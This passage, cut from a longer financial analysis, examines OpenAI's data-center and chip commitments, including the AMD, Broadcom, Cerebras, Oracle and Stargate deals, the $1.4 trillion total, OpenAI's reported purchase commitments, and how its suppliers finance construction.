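4. OpenAI sells them on the stock market. At $206 each, it receives about $5.5 billion.
5. The first gigawatt has therefore cost $24.5 billion after the share sale, 18% less than the original price.

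The $206 share price comes from GamesBeat, which valued all 160 million shares at about $33 billion when the companies announced the deal. Before the announcement, AMD was worth about $267 billion, or $165 a share, which would have made OpenAI's potential stake worth about $26 billion. The announcement pushed the shares up more than 23% before the market opened.

OpenAI could not receive the full $33 billion worth of shares at that price, however, because it gets all 160 million only if AMD's share price reaches $600. They would then be worth $96 billion, a 53% discount on the assumed $180 billion bill for 6 gigawatts. OpenAI would get less if it sold each batch as it vested. If the price rose evenly from $206 to $600 over the six stages, those sales would raise about $64 billion, a 36% discount. If the price stayed near $206, some shares would never vest and the discount would be below 18%.

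AMD funds this discount by issuing new shares, so it still collects the full cash price of the chips. The cost falls on existing shareholders, who would own about 91% of the company if OpenAI bought all the shares it was promised. Investors still seem to have thought the deal worthwhile, since the initial rise in the share price added about $61 billion to AMD's value, much more than the promised shares were worth.

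OpenAI has to arrange payment for the chips before it gets the shares under the warrant, so it still needs financing. The discount is also least reliable when OpenAI would need it most, because a fall in demand for AI would probably reduce both OpenAI's revenue and AMD's share price.

### Broadcom: OpenAI's own chips

On 13 October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. Broadcom helps develop the chips and supplies them in racks with its own networking equipment. The companies planned to start deployment in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

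They had signed a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet sets out the main terms of a deal before the parties write the full contract, and it usually leaves them free to withdraw. The announcement didn't include a price or a minimum purchase.

OpenAI has a strong financial reason to design its own chips. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's cost of producing and delivering its products was only 25% of its revenue. At that margin, equipment that Nvidia sells for $37.5 billion costs it about $9.4 billion to supply. Broadcom also needs to make a profit, and OpenAI has to pay its own chip designers, but OpenAI could still pay much less than Nvidia charges. A chip made for OpenAI's models can also leave out features that only other customers need.

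The schedule for the Broadcom agreement has become clearer and slower. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in December 2025 not to expect much from the agreement in 2026. In March 2026 he said OpenAI would deploy its first-generation chip in volume in 2027, with more than 1 gigawatt of capacity. To reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, OpenAI would have to install most of the rest in two years, at roughly 4 gigawatts a year. Each year's installation would be close to the size of its entire Oracle contract.

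### Cerebras: a smaller deal with a price

Cerebras makes unusually large chips, each from a whole silicon wafer, that are particularly fast at inference. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, delivered in stages through 2028. News reports valued the contract at more than $10 billion. Cerebras runs the machines and OpenAI pays to use them, so the contract is more like OpenAI's cloud rentals than its other chip agreements.

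In April The Information reported that OpenAI would pay Cerebras more than $20 billion over three years and receive warrants for Cerebras shares, in an arrangement similar to AMD's. If the $20 billion buys the original 750 megawatts for three years, the price is $8.9 billion per gigawatt-year, about two-thirds of Oracle's rate. The price would be higher if much of the capacity arrived late in the period, and lower if the larger sum also bought more capacity.

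### Stargate: a program made of separate projects

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. They planned to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, and later described the goal as 10 gigawatts. SoftBank took responsibility for the financing and OpenAI for operations.

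The $500 billion was an investment goal for the whole group, not a sum OpenAI alone had agreed to pay. OpenAI later also used the Stargate name for separate projects with different owners and contracts. Under its 4.5-gigawatt Stargate agreement with Oracle, for example, Oracle pays for the equipment and charges OpenAI to use it.

The first campus was in Abilene, Texas. In September 2025 the partners added five American sites, as described in *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*:

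- Shackelford County, Texas, with Oracle
- Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with Oracle
- a Midwestern site, later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin, with Oracle
- Lordstown, Ohio, with SoftBank
- Milam County, Texas, with SoftBank's SB Energy

Together with Abilene and some projects with CoreWeave, these sites brought the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. In October, a site in Saline Township, Michigan, raised the planned total above 8 gigawatts. Within a year, the partners had planned sites for most of the 10 gigawatts.

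Construction has gone unevenly. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), which summarizes a Datacenter Knowledge article, described serious risks to the program. In October, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that power and permit problems had disrupted some Stargate sites. Oracle had warned partners in New Mexico that the power supply might be delayed, though it was keeping to its opening date. Oracle's November update on Abilene and Shackelford was positive.

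OpenAI has also given up capacity at several locations. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus from about 1.2 gigawatts to 2 gigawatts. Microsoft later leased new capacity next to the campus from Crusoe, the campus's developer. Microsoft also took over capacity that OpenAI had planned to rent in Narvik, Norway. These data centers may still get built, but OpenAI no longer has to pay for them directly.

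Stargate UK made less progress. OpenAI paused it in April, blaming energy costs and regulation. In July, Дорошенко reported in *OpenAI та Nvidia відмовляються від Stargate UK* that OpenAI and Nvidia were abandoning the project, though the cancellation is less well established than the pause. According to the article, OpenAI had never visited the site, and $26 billion of the announced investment was only a theoretical estimate of what the equipment would cost.

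In the same months, OpenAI added much larger American sites: the 3.2-gigawatt Georgia project in July, at a reported cost of more than $30 billion, and the 8-gigawatt Ohio lease in August. Together they exceed the entire original Stargate goal and are far larger than the capacity OpenAI gave up in Texas and Europe. OpenAI did not use the Stargate name when it announced the Ohio lease, so a count of Stargate sites alone would miss its biggest project.

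Local politics could still slow construction. OpenAI discussed revising its 2027 capacity expectations after candidates who favored restricting data centers won races in the November 2026 elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

### Status of the agreements

The table below classifies each deal by the firmest evidence available. A binding contract can still let OpenAI pay less if the supplier delivers late.

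| Deal or site | Size | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia letter of intent | 10 GW and up to $100 billion of investment | Replaced | Nvidia bought $30 billion of shares instead |
| Nvidia total through 2030 | About 12 GW, possibly 16 | Mixture of contracts and plans | Nvidia counts "existing and planned" commitments |
| Ohio campus | 8 GW | Conditional agreement | OpenAI signed, but construction needs permits, power and financing |
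| AMD | 6 GW | Binding contract | "Definitive agreement"; the warrant has separate conditions |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | Similar to a letter of intent when announced | The companies had signed a term sheet |
| Cerebras | 750 MW, over $10 billion at first | Binding contract | OpenAI agreed to buy capacity through 2028 |
| Stargate as a whole | 10 GW and $500 billion | Investment plan | Each site has its own contracts |
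| Stargate sites with Oracle | 4.5 GW | Binding contract | OpenAI's $300 billion capacity agreement covers them |
| Georgia | 3.2 GW, over $30 billion | Planned project | The reported cost does not show what OpenAI must pay |
| Abilene expansion | About 0.8 GW | Reported dropped | Microsoft leased capacity next to the campus |
| Narvik, Norway | Part of the planned site | Transferred | Microsoft took over the capacity |
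| Stargate UK | No firm total | Paused, reportedly dropped | OpenAI cited energy costs and regulation |

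## The $1.4 trillion total and what it counted

Altman first gave the $1.4 trillion total in late October 2025, after OpenAI had announced deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom over the previous two months. He repeated it several times over the next ten days, in slightly different words, but did not list the amounts behind it. Readers have to work out what it included from his wording, the implied price per gigawatt and the deals themselves.

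### The first statements

On 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its corporate restructuring, Altman answered questions on a livestream. He said OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, or roughly 30 gigawatts of data-center capacity, according to an Axios report carried in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). The total included the deals with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Oracle and other partners.

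In the same session Altman described a much larger ambition, not included in the $1.4 trillion, to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week. "To be clear, we're not committed to this yet," he said, as quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. He hoped to cut the cost to about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life. At that price, a gigawatt a week would cost just over $1 trillion a year.

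The next day Altman posted on X that the 30 gigawatts had a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*. Total cost of ownership normally means an asset's purchase price plus the cost of running it over its life. He said OpenAI was "comfortable with this" because it expected its models and revenue to keep improving.

Neither statement gave a time period. The eight-year period first appeared in another X post on 6 November, in which Altman wrote that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion". Bort (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*, described this as Altman clarifying the totals, but "looking at commitments" is vaguer than having committed to spend the money, and could include deals that OpenAI was still negotiating.

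### Altman's answer on revenue

Between the two X posts, Altman appeared on an episode of the BG2 podcast released on 31 October. The host, technology investor Brad Gerstner, asked how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could make $1.4 trillion of commitments. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). According to PPC Land, he also said that plenty of people would love to buy OpenAI's shares, including some who worried aloud about its spending on compute.

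Altman also said that OpenAI was making "a forward bet" on steep revenue growth. He expected the money to come from ChatGPT, from selling computing capacity to other companies, from consumer devices and from AI that automates science. When Gerstner suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman said, "How about '27?" He admitted that OpenAI could stumble, but the danger he described was having too little computing capacity to earn the forecast revenue.

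The leaked accounts later showed that the reported $13 billion was right for the year. Altman's reply makes sense only if he meant the annualized run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is well above its revenue for the calendar year. In his 6 November post, Altman expected the run rate to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI later said it had. But $1.4 trillion over eight years averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times that run rate, so the plan depended on the growth forecast whichever measure he used.

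### The backstop dispute

The 6 November post mainly responded to a remark by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. At a Wall Street Journal event the day before, she said the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" to help finance data-center chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." With a backstopped loan, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower can't, so lenders charge less. Friar wanted this for OpenAI's infrastructure loans, partly so the company could always afford the newest chips, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. She soon withdrew the remark.

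Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centers and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added, as quoted by CIOL (2025). He did support governments building and owning computing capacity for their own use, and guaranteeing loans for chip factories in the United States. OpenAI had discussed those loan guarantees with officials.

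Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, was not satisfied and wrote to Altman about a request that OpenAI had sent the White House on 27 October, the day before the livestream (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit, created for chip manufacturing, to AI servers and data centers. It had also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of electrical grid equipment.

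The request does not strictly contradict Altman's denial, because a tax credit is not a loan guarantee and the guarantees would have gone to manufacturers. But the credit would have made the data centers in the $1.4 trillion plan cheaper at public expense. Warren was also right that Altman had ruled out guarantees only for OpenAI's own data centers, not for the AI industry as a whole.

Her office tried to check whether OpenAI could afford the plan. It started with OpenAI's revenue forecasts of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion by 2030, and generously assumed $200 billion a year from 2029 through 2033. That adds up to $1.1 trillion, $300 billion short of the $1.4 trillion total. The same letter cites forecasts of $30 billion for 2026 and $60 billion for 2027, and including them would shrink the gap to $210 billion. However, the calculation assumes that OpenAI spends all its revenue on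 infrastructure and none on staff or marketing, and that revenue doesn't grow after 2029. It is therefore better evidence of how much the plan relied on future growth than of the size of any shortfall.

### The implied price per gigawatt

Altman's two numbers give a price:

$1.4 trillion ÷ 30 gigawatts = $46.7 billion per gigawatt

Both numbers are rounded. If the true values were from $1.35 trillion to $1.45 trillion and from 29 to 31 gigawatts, the price per gigawatt could be between $44 billion and $50 billion.

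This is very close to other estimates of the cost of building and equipping a data center. Stargate's plan implied $50 billion per gigawatt, and The Information used around $50 billion in September 2025. According to Nenni in *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*, Citi analysts used the same figure in October and said it covered computing hardware, energy infrastructure and construction.

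The $1.4 trillion looks like the cost of building and equipping 30 gigawatts of data centers rather than renting them. OpenAI's contract with Oracle costs about $67 billion per gigawatt over five years, so renting 30 gigawatts at that rate would cost about $2 trillion.

Altman's phrase "total cost of ownership" should also include running costs, the largest of which is probably electricity. At an assumed seven cents per kilowatt-hour, a constant gigawatt of power costs about $600 million a year, or $3 billion over five years. That would add only 6% to a building cost of $50 billion, which is less than the uncertainty from rounding. Whether or not Altman included electricity, most of the total must be chips, buildings and power equipment.

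The price of a site does not show who pays for it. Altman could have counted the full cost of a site that OpenAI rents from Oracle as an OpenAI commitment, even though OpenAI never pays that cost directly. Other companies were clearly covering some of the initial cost. OpenAI's suppliers had already taken on about $96 billion of debt by November 2025, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025).

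OpenAI could end up paying more or less than $1.4 trillion for the same 30 gigawatts. The landlord's interest payments and profit raise the rent, but a landlord that expects to find another tenant when the lease ends can charge OpenAI less than the full cost.

### Rebuilding the total from the deals

Nvidia's letter of intent covered 10 gigawatts, AMD's agreement 6, Broadcom's plan 10 and Oracle's contract 4.5, for a total of 30.5. Axios named the same four partners. If Altman reached "roughly 30" by adding these deals, about two-thirds of the capacity came from Nvidia and Broadcom, and OpenAI had no final contract with either at the time.

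The dollar amounts don't match as closely. The 26 gigawatts in the three chip agreements would cost $1.3 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave had a combined face value of about $610 billion in November 2025, before the later Amazon expansion. Together, the chip agreements and contracts come to about $1.91 trillion, roughly $500 billion more than Altman's total.

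Outside analysts counted the commitments differently. Citi included only the three chip agreements, at the full cost of building the sites. A November 2025 tally of seven suppliers, covering 2025 to 2035, also included the cloud contracts but reached only $1.15 trillion. The table compares both estimates with the simple sum.

| Deal | November 2025 tally | Citi's method | Everything added together |
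|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 10 GW | $100 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Broadcom, 10 GW | $350 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| AMD, 6 GW | $90 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Oracle | $300 billion | Not counted | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not counted | $250 billion |
| Amazon, original contract | $38 billion | Not counted | $38 billion |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion | Not counted | $22 billion |
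| Total | $1.15 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.91 trillion |

The Nvidia row makes the most difference. The lowest tally used $100 billion, which is the amount Nvidia intended to invest in OpenAI, not the cost of 10 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. It valued Broadcom's chips at $35 billion per gigawatt, which covers the equipment but not the building, and AMD's at only $15 billion. Using $35 billion per gigawatt for all three would raise the total from $1.15 trillion to $1.52 trillion.

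Citi's method is more consistent, but Citi misleadingly described the $1.3 trillion as OpenAI's capital expenditure by 2030. OpenAI mostly rents and would not own many of these assets. Citi also assumed that all 26 gigawatts would be ready in about five years, whereas Altman spread a similar sum over eight.

HSBC, another bank, put OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure deals at more than $1.8 trillion, according to CRE Daily's *Funding Gap Threatens OpenAI Data Center Expansion*. It put the contracted capacity at 36 gigawatts, according to TelecomLive's *OpenAI’s compute rental outgo could see $207 billion shortfall, HSBC estimates*. That is again about $50 billion per gigawatt, so HSBC's total is higher than Altman's mostly because it counted more capacity.

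HSBC attributed 4 of the 36 gigawatts to the new Microsoft and Amazon contracts, leaving 32 from earlier deals. That is close to Altman's 30, so he may have left out the Microsoft purchase, which OpenAI announced on the day of the livestream. Warren assumed he had included it, and her letter listed the $250 billion as part of the $1.4 trillion. Altman gave the same total on 28 October and 6 November. Adding Microsoft and Amazon between those dates should have raised it to nearly $1.7 trillion, so he probably either included Microsoft from the start or never did.

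HSBC also forecast that OpenAI itself would pay $1.4 trillion by 2033, including $792 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). CRE Daily described these sums as rent. The total matches Altman's, but it is not independent confirmation that he was counting OpenAI's own bills, because HSBC's analysts knew his number. PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing* reports that they attributed a forecast of $1.4 trillion over eight years to OpenAI. HSBC's model shows that the total can be read as rent, but it doesn't establish that Altman meant it that way.

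### Double counting

The simple sum of $1.91 trillion is too high because it counts some equipment more than once. A chip agreement covers processors, a cloud contract covers the use of a data center full of processors, and Stargate covers the sites, so the same chip can be counted under all three.

The same Nvidia chip could count toward three of these commitments if it is installed at the Shackelford campus in Texas, which Oracle is equipping for OpenAI. OpenAI pays to use the chip through its Oracle contract, and the chip is part of Stargate's $500 billion because the campus is a Stargate site. It could also count toward the 10 gigawatts in Nvidia's letter of intent, which covered Nvidia systems and did not exclude those in rented data centers.

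For a whole gigawatt of such chips, the three entries would be about $50 billion under the Nvidia letter, $67 billion of rent under the Oracle contract and $50 billion of Stargate investment, for a total of $167 billion. Of these, OpenAI pays only the rent, which Oracle uses to recover what it spent on the chips and the campus.

OpenAI's announcements show that the categories overlap. When OpenAI (2025) named five new Stargate sites in September 2025, it included the Oracle agreement and some CoreWeave projects in Stargate's planned $400 billion. It also said that Oracle had been delivering Nvidia racks to the first Stargate campus, in Abilene, since June. Adding Stargate to the Oracle and CoreWeave contracts therefore counts at least part of each contract twice.

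A story carried by Newsio that same week similarly described 17 gigawatts of new projects with Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank, worth about $850 billion. The 17 gigawatts equal the 10 in the Nvidia letter plus the nearly 7 that OpenAI had planned for Stargate. If all the Stargate sites used chips covered by the letter, the total would have been only 10 gigawatts, or $500 billion.

Counting only chips or only sites avoids this double counting. Citi counted only chips, and a gigawatt of Broadcom chips can't also be a gigawatt of AMD chips, so its 26-gigawatt total contains none. But the total leaves out any capacity outside the three agreements, such as Amazon's.

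Altman's own total may double-count some capacity. If he reached 30 gigawatts by adding Oracle's 4.5 to the 26 from the chip agreements, and Oracle's sites use chips from those agreements, then the total without the overlap is only 26 gigawatts. At the price per gigawatt his figures imply, that would cost about $1.2 trillion. He may equally have removed the overlap and included other deals he didn't name.

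### OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025

OpenAI had a small fraction of the 30 gigawatts when Altman announced them. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives the company's capacity and annualized revenue for three years. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
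| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar did not say whether the capacity figures are yearly averages or year-end values, but they are probably year-end values. The Information reported that OpenAI had 230 megawatts at the start of 2024, which fits her figure of 0.2 gigawatts for 2023. The Information also reported that OpenAI expected to finish 2025 with about 2.4 gigawatts of Nvidia-powered capacity. By Friar's count it fell about a fifth short, unless the two figures measure power differently.

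Thirty gigawatts is almost 16 times OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Reaching it in eight years would take growth of about 41% a year, much slower than in 2024 and 2025, when capacity tripled each year. But the physical expansion would be much harder, because OpenAI would have to add an average of 3.5 gigawatts a year, compared with the 1.3 it added in 2025. If the 30 gigawatts are all new capacity, as Briefly described them in its summary of the livestream, OpenAI would end up with about 32.

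In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* reported that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States, adding more than 3 in 90 days. "Securing" capacity means arranging for it, and much of it did not yet exist, so such announcements can make OpenAI seem further along than it is. The Abilene campus, the program's most advanced site, is planned at about 1.2 gigawatts.

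Friar argued that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more capacity would have brought in more customers. The steady $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt is consistent with this, but the ratio would be about as steady if OpenAI rented more capacity whenever demand grew. In that case, building 30 gigawatts would not by itself bring in the customers to pay for them.

If the ratio did hold, 30 gigawatts would bring in about $315 billion a year, in line with Altman's forecast of "hundreds of billions". But a cost of $46.7 billion per gigawatt, spread over the five-year equipment life that Altman mentioned, comes to $9.3 billion a year. That would leave OpenAI little more than $1 billion per gigawatt for salaries and everything else. At Oracle's average rent of $13.3 billion a year, OpenAI would lose money on every gigawatt. It would need to earn more from each gigawatt or pay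 much less for it. If the price fell to the $20 billion per gigawatt that Altman hopes for, the yearly cost would be $4 billion.

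## What OpenAI is bound to pay and who finances the building

Altman's $1.4 trillion mixed signed contracts with looser plans. OpenAI has not published its accounts, which would help separate the two because companies disclose their large purchase contracts there. It would have to publish them if it listed its shares. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document American companies file before a listing, but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Three months later, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI still had no public filing on 14 November, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), which draws on a ledger of AI computing contracts.

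The evidence on what OpenAI must pay therefore comes from journalists who have seen its accounts, from its suppliers' filings and from analysts' estimates.

### The accounts at the end of March 2026

The most detailed look at OpenAI's obligations came in June 2026 from The Information's *OpenAI’s Light Balance Sheet Could Face a Hard Look Before IPO*. According to a summary in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, the accounts showed the following for 31 March 2026:

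- no debt
- less than $750 million of lease liabilities
- $46 million of capital expenditure in the quarter
- about $665 billion of purchase commitments

Most of the commitments are long-term deals to rent data centers and chips. They equal about 50 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue and almost 900 times its lease liabilities.

The Next Web wrote that The Information had reviewed OpenAI's financial statements, while ChainCatcher's *OpenAI's confidential IPO documents revealed* (2026) attributed the figures to the draft S-1. Both accounts may be right, since an S-1 contains financial statements. Vested Finance's *OpenAI has reportedly taken on $0 debt* says the March figures appear to be unaudited.

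The announced contracts are large enough to account for the $665 billion total. Those with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon alone have a face value of $688 billion. Without Oracle's $300 billion, everything OpenAI had announced by March, including the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts and the older Azure purchases, comes to about $450 billion. The total must therefore include most of the Oracle deal, unless OpenAI has a very large unreported contract.

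Including Oracle's, the announced contracts come to about $750 billion, which is more than the accounts show. OpenAI had already paid for some of that capacity by March, and the CoreWeave amounts are maximums. OpenAI may also have left purchases it could cancel cheaply out of the accounts.

### Why purchase commitments are not debt

OpenAI's purchase commitments are not debt because its suppliers have not yet delivered most of the capacity. OpenAI records the cost as each supplier provides the service, and any bill it hasn't paid by the end of the quarter becomes a liability. The $3.64 billion OpenAI owed Microsoft at the end of 2025 was this kind of liability.

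Leases follow different rules. Under American accounting standards, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of a particular asset, such as a building or an identified set of servers, for a period of time. Ordinary cloud contracts usually don't contain leases because the provider runs the machines and can move a customer's work between them. A contract for a whole campus that serves only OpenAI is harder to classify, and its classification depends partly on who decides how the equipment is used.

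Even a lease stays off the balance sheet until the landlord makes the asset available. The tenant then records a liability equal to the fixed payments, discounted for the time until each one is due. A tenant owing $1 billion at the end of each year for 20 years would record about $9.8 billion at an 8% interest rate, rather than $20 billion.

OpenAI signed its Ohio lease in August 2026, so the March figures don't include it. The lease will probably reach the balance sheet in stages, and the first capacity should open in 2028. Leases that have been signed but have not started can be very large. AIStockWire reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, estimated in its published listing documents that future payments on such leases totaled $451.2 billion as of 30 September.

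How much of its purchase commitments OpenAI must pay depends on its right to cancel them. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts at face value. OpenAI can cancel part of the $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and Cerebras. The public documents give no cancellation terms for the other $688 billion, which matches the combined value of the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon contracts.

Anthropic's terms are much clearer than OpenAI's. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can still end the contracts with those minimums if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. OpenAI may have agreed to similar terms, but outsiders can't yet calculate the least it could end up paying.

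### The two figures of $665 billion

In February 2026, four months before its story on the accounts, The Information had used the same number for OpenAI's forecast of what it would spend on running and training AI through 2030. It is unclear from the sources whether the February forecast and the March commitments cover the same spending.

The forecast and the commitments should differ by definition, because the forecast stops at the end of 2030 while the commitments cover the full length of each contract. The forecast should also include capacity that OpenAI expected to need but had not yet contracted to buy.

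Under the payment schedules estimated earlier, $110 billion to $168 billion of the cloud contracts is due after 2030. If the $665 billion of commitments includes all of that, only about $500 billion to $555 billion is due by the end of 2030. In that case, OpenAI would still have needed to sign contracts for at least $110 billion of its forecast.

The match could be a coincidence, or one of the figures could be mislabeled. Coincidence seems more likely, because the June story gave its figure as of a balance-sheet date and the announced contracts support a total of roughly that size. But the match does not prove that OpenAI had signed contracts for everything in its forecast.

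### Bernstein's estimate of the payments

Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's disclosed computing deals would cost $614 billion through 2030 if every contract ran on schedule, with annual payments peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*).

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, Epoch AI reports. If Bernstein's total starts in 2026, the remaining $564 billion averages $141 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, nearly three times the 2026 figure. The 2031 peak is about five times the $36 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026, according to Stan.

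Bernstein appears to have included more than the four large cloud contracts, which total about $710 billion. Its total through 2030 plus the 2031 payment is $798 billion. The difference could include chip purchases or the Ohio lease.

The total through 2030 depends heavily on every contract running on schedule, because OpenAI's costs start as suppliers bring capacity into use. If every payment planned for 2027 or later came a year late, and OpenAI spent another $50 billion in 2027, the payment planned for 2030 would move into 2031. That payment would be between $141 billion and $184 billion if the original payments rose every year until 2031, so the total through 2030 would fall to between $480 billion and $523 billion.

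A delay only postpones the payments, but a cancellation removes them unless OpenAI rents replacement capacity elsewhere. OpenAI could also spend more than Bernstein estimates by signing new contracts, which may explain why the estimate is lower than the $750 billion OpenAI was forecasting by July.

| Total | What it counts | Date of the figure | Payments after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $665 billion | OpenAI's forecast spending on running and training AI | February 2026 | Excluded |
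| $665 billion | OpenAI's purchase commitments, as reported by The Information | 31 March 2026 | Included |
| $614 billion | Bernstein's estimate of payments under disclosed deals | November 2026 | Excluded |
| $730.4 billion | Face value of signed contracts, including ceilings, on AIStockWire's ledger | November 2026 | Included |

PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's $852 billion valuation assumes the company will stop burning cash before its infrastructure obligations peak. On Bernstein's schedule, that gives OpenAI until about 2031. PitchBook calculates that OpenAI can meet this deadline only because its revenue-share payments to Microsoft are capped. It puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028.

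### How suppliers finance the data centers

Somebody has to pay for a data center long before OpenAI's rent covers the cost. Arrangements vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. OpenAI signs a contract for several years of capacity.
2. The cloud company or developer uses the contract to persuade banks and investors to lend it money. It may also sell new shares.
3. It builds the site, and either it or another company installs the chips.
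4. OpenAI starts paying as capacity becomes available.
5. The supplier uses the rent to cover its running costs, pay interest and repay the loans.

A senior OpenAI executive told the Financial Times that the strategy was to "leverage other people's balance sheets", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Backers Could Rack Up $100 Billion in Debt*. The newspaper put the partners' debt at $96 billion in November 2025, but they had not yet borrowed all of it. Fortune (2025) gives the breakdown:

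- SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion.
- The investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the developer Crusoe had taken out $28 billion of loans.
- Oracle, the developer Vantage and their banks were still discussing another $38 billion.

Even the largest technology companies increasingly need outside money. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, cites projections that capital expenditure at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. To fill the gap, the companies are turning to leases, joint ventures and loans tied to individual projects.

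Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, less than Nvidia's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion. About two-thirds of the cost is computing equipment, and the rest is property and power infrastructure. OpenAI's Oracle contract implies rent of $13.3 billion a year for a campus this size, so a supplier would need just over three years to recover $41 billion, before interest and running costs. If OpenAI stopped paying after two years, the supplier would have collected less than $27 billion and would be left with used chips.

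### Oracle's backlog and borrowing

Oracle reported a backlog of $638 billion in mid-2026, up 363% in a year, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. OpenAI's $300 billion contract would be about 47% of that. The investment bank Jefferies had earlier put OpenAI's share at 58%, according to AIgazine. The share probably fell because Oracle added business from other customers, not because OpenAI's contract shrank.

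About $75 billion of the backlog, only 12% of the total, involves customers who pay in advance or supply their own chips, which reduces the amount Oracle has to raise. 鲍 and 张 do not say whether OpenAI is one of these customers.

Oracle's building program costs far more than the cash its operations generate. 鲍 and 张 report capital expenditure of $55.66 billion and negative free cash flow of $23.69 billion for the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, but these figures are probably for the whole year, because Oracle expected to spend only about $70 billion, net, in all of fiscal 2027. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so Oracle's operations generated about $32 billion. If they generate the same amount in fiscal 2027, the company will be about $38 billion short.

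Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders, half of it by selling new shares on the stock market over time. Oracle would owe lenders interest even if OpenAI didn't pay its rent. New shareholders would share that risk, but existing ones would own a smaller part of the company. By November, Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract.

Oracle still faces risk after securing the money, because it has to repay its lenders even if OpenAI pays late. Most of the capacity OpenAI has ordered from Oracle was still under development in September.

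### Nvidia's guarantees

Some lenders and landlords want more security than OpenAI's promise to pay. Nvidia has provided it by agreeing to pay some data-center tenants' rent if they default. A landlord with such a guarantee can usually borrow more cheaply, because its lenders can rely on Nvidia's finances as well as the tenant's.

By July 2026, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, according to a count by The Information cited in *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026). The total includes promises to buy computing capacity and covers projects for many companies, so it doesn't measure Nvidia's support for OpenAI.

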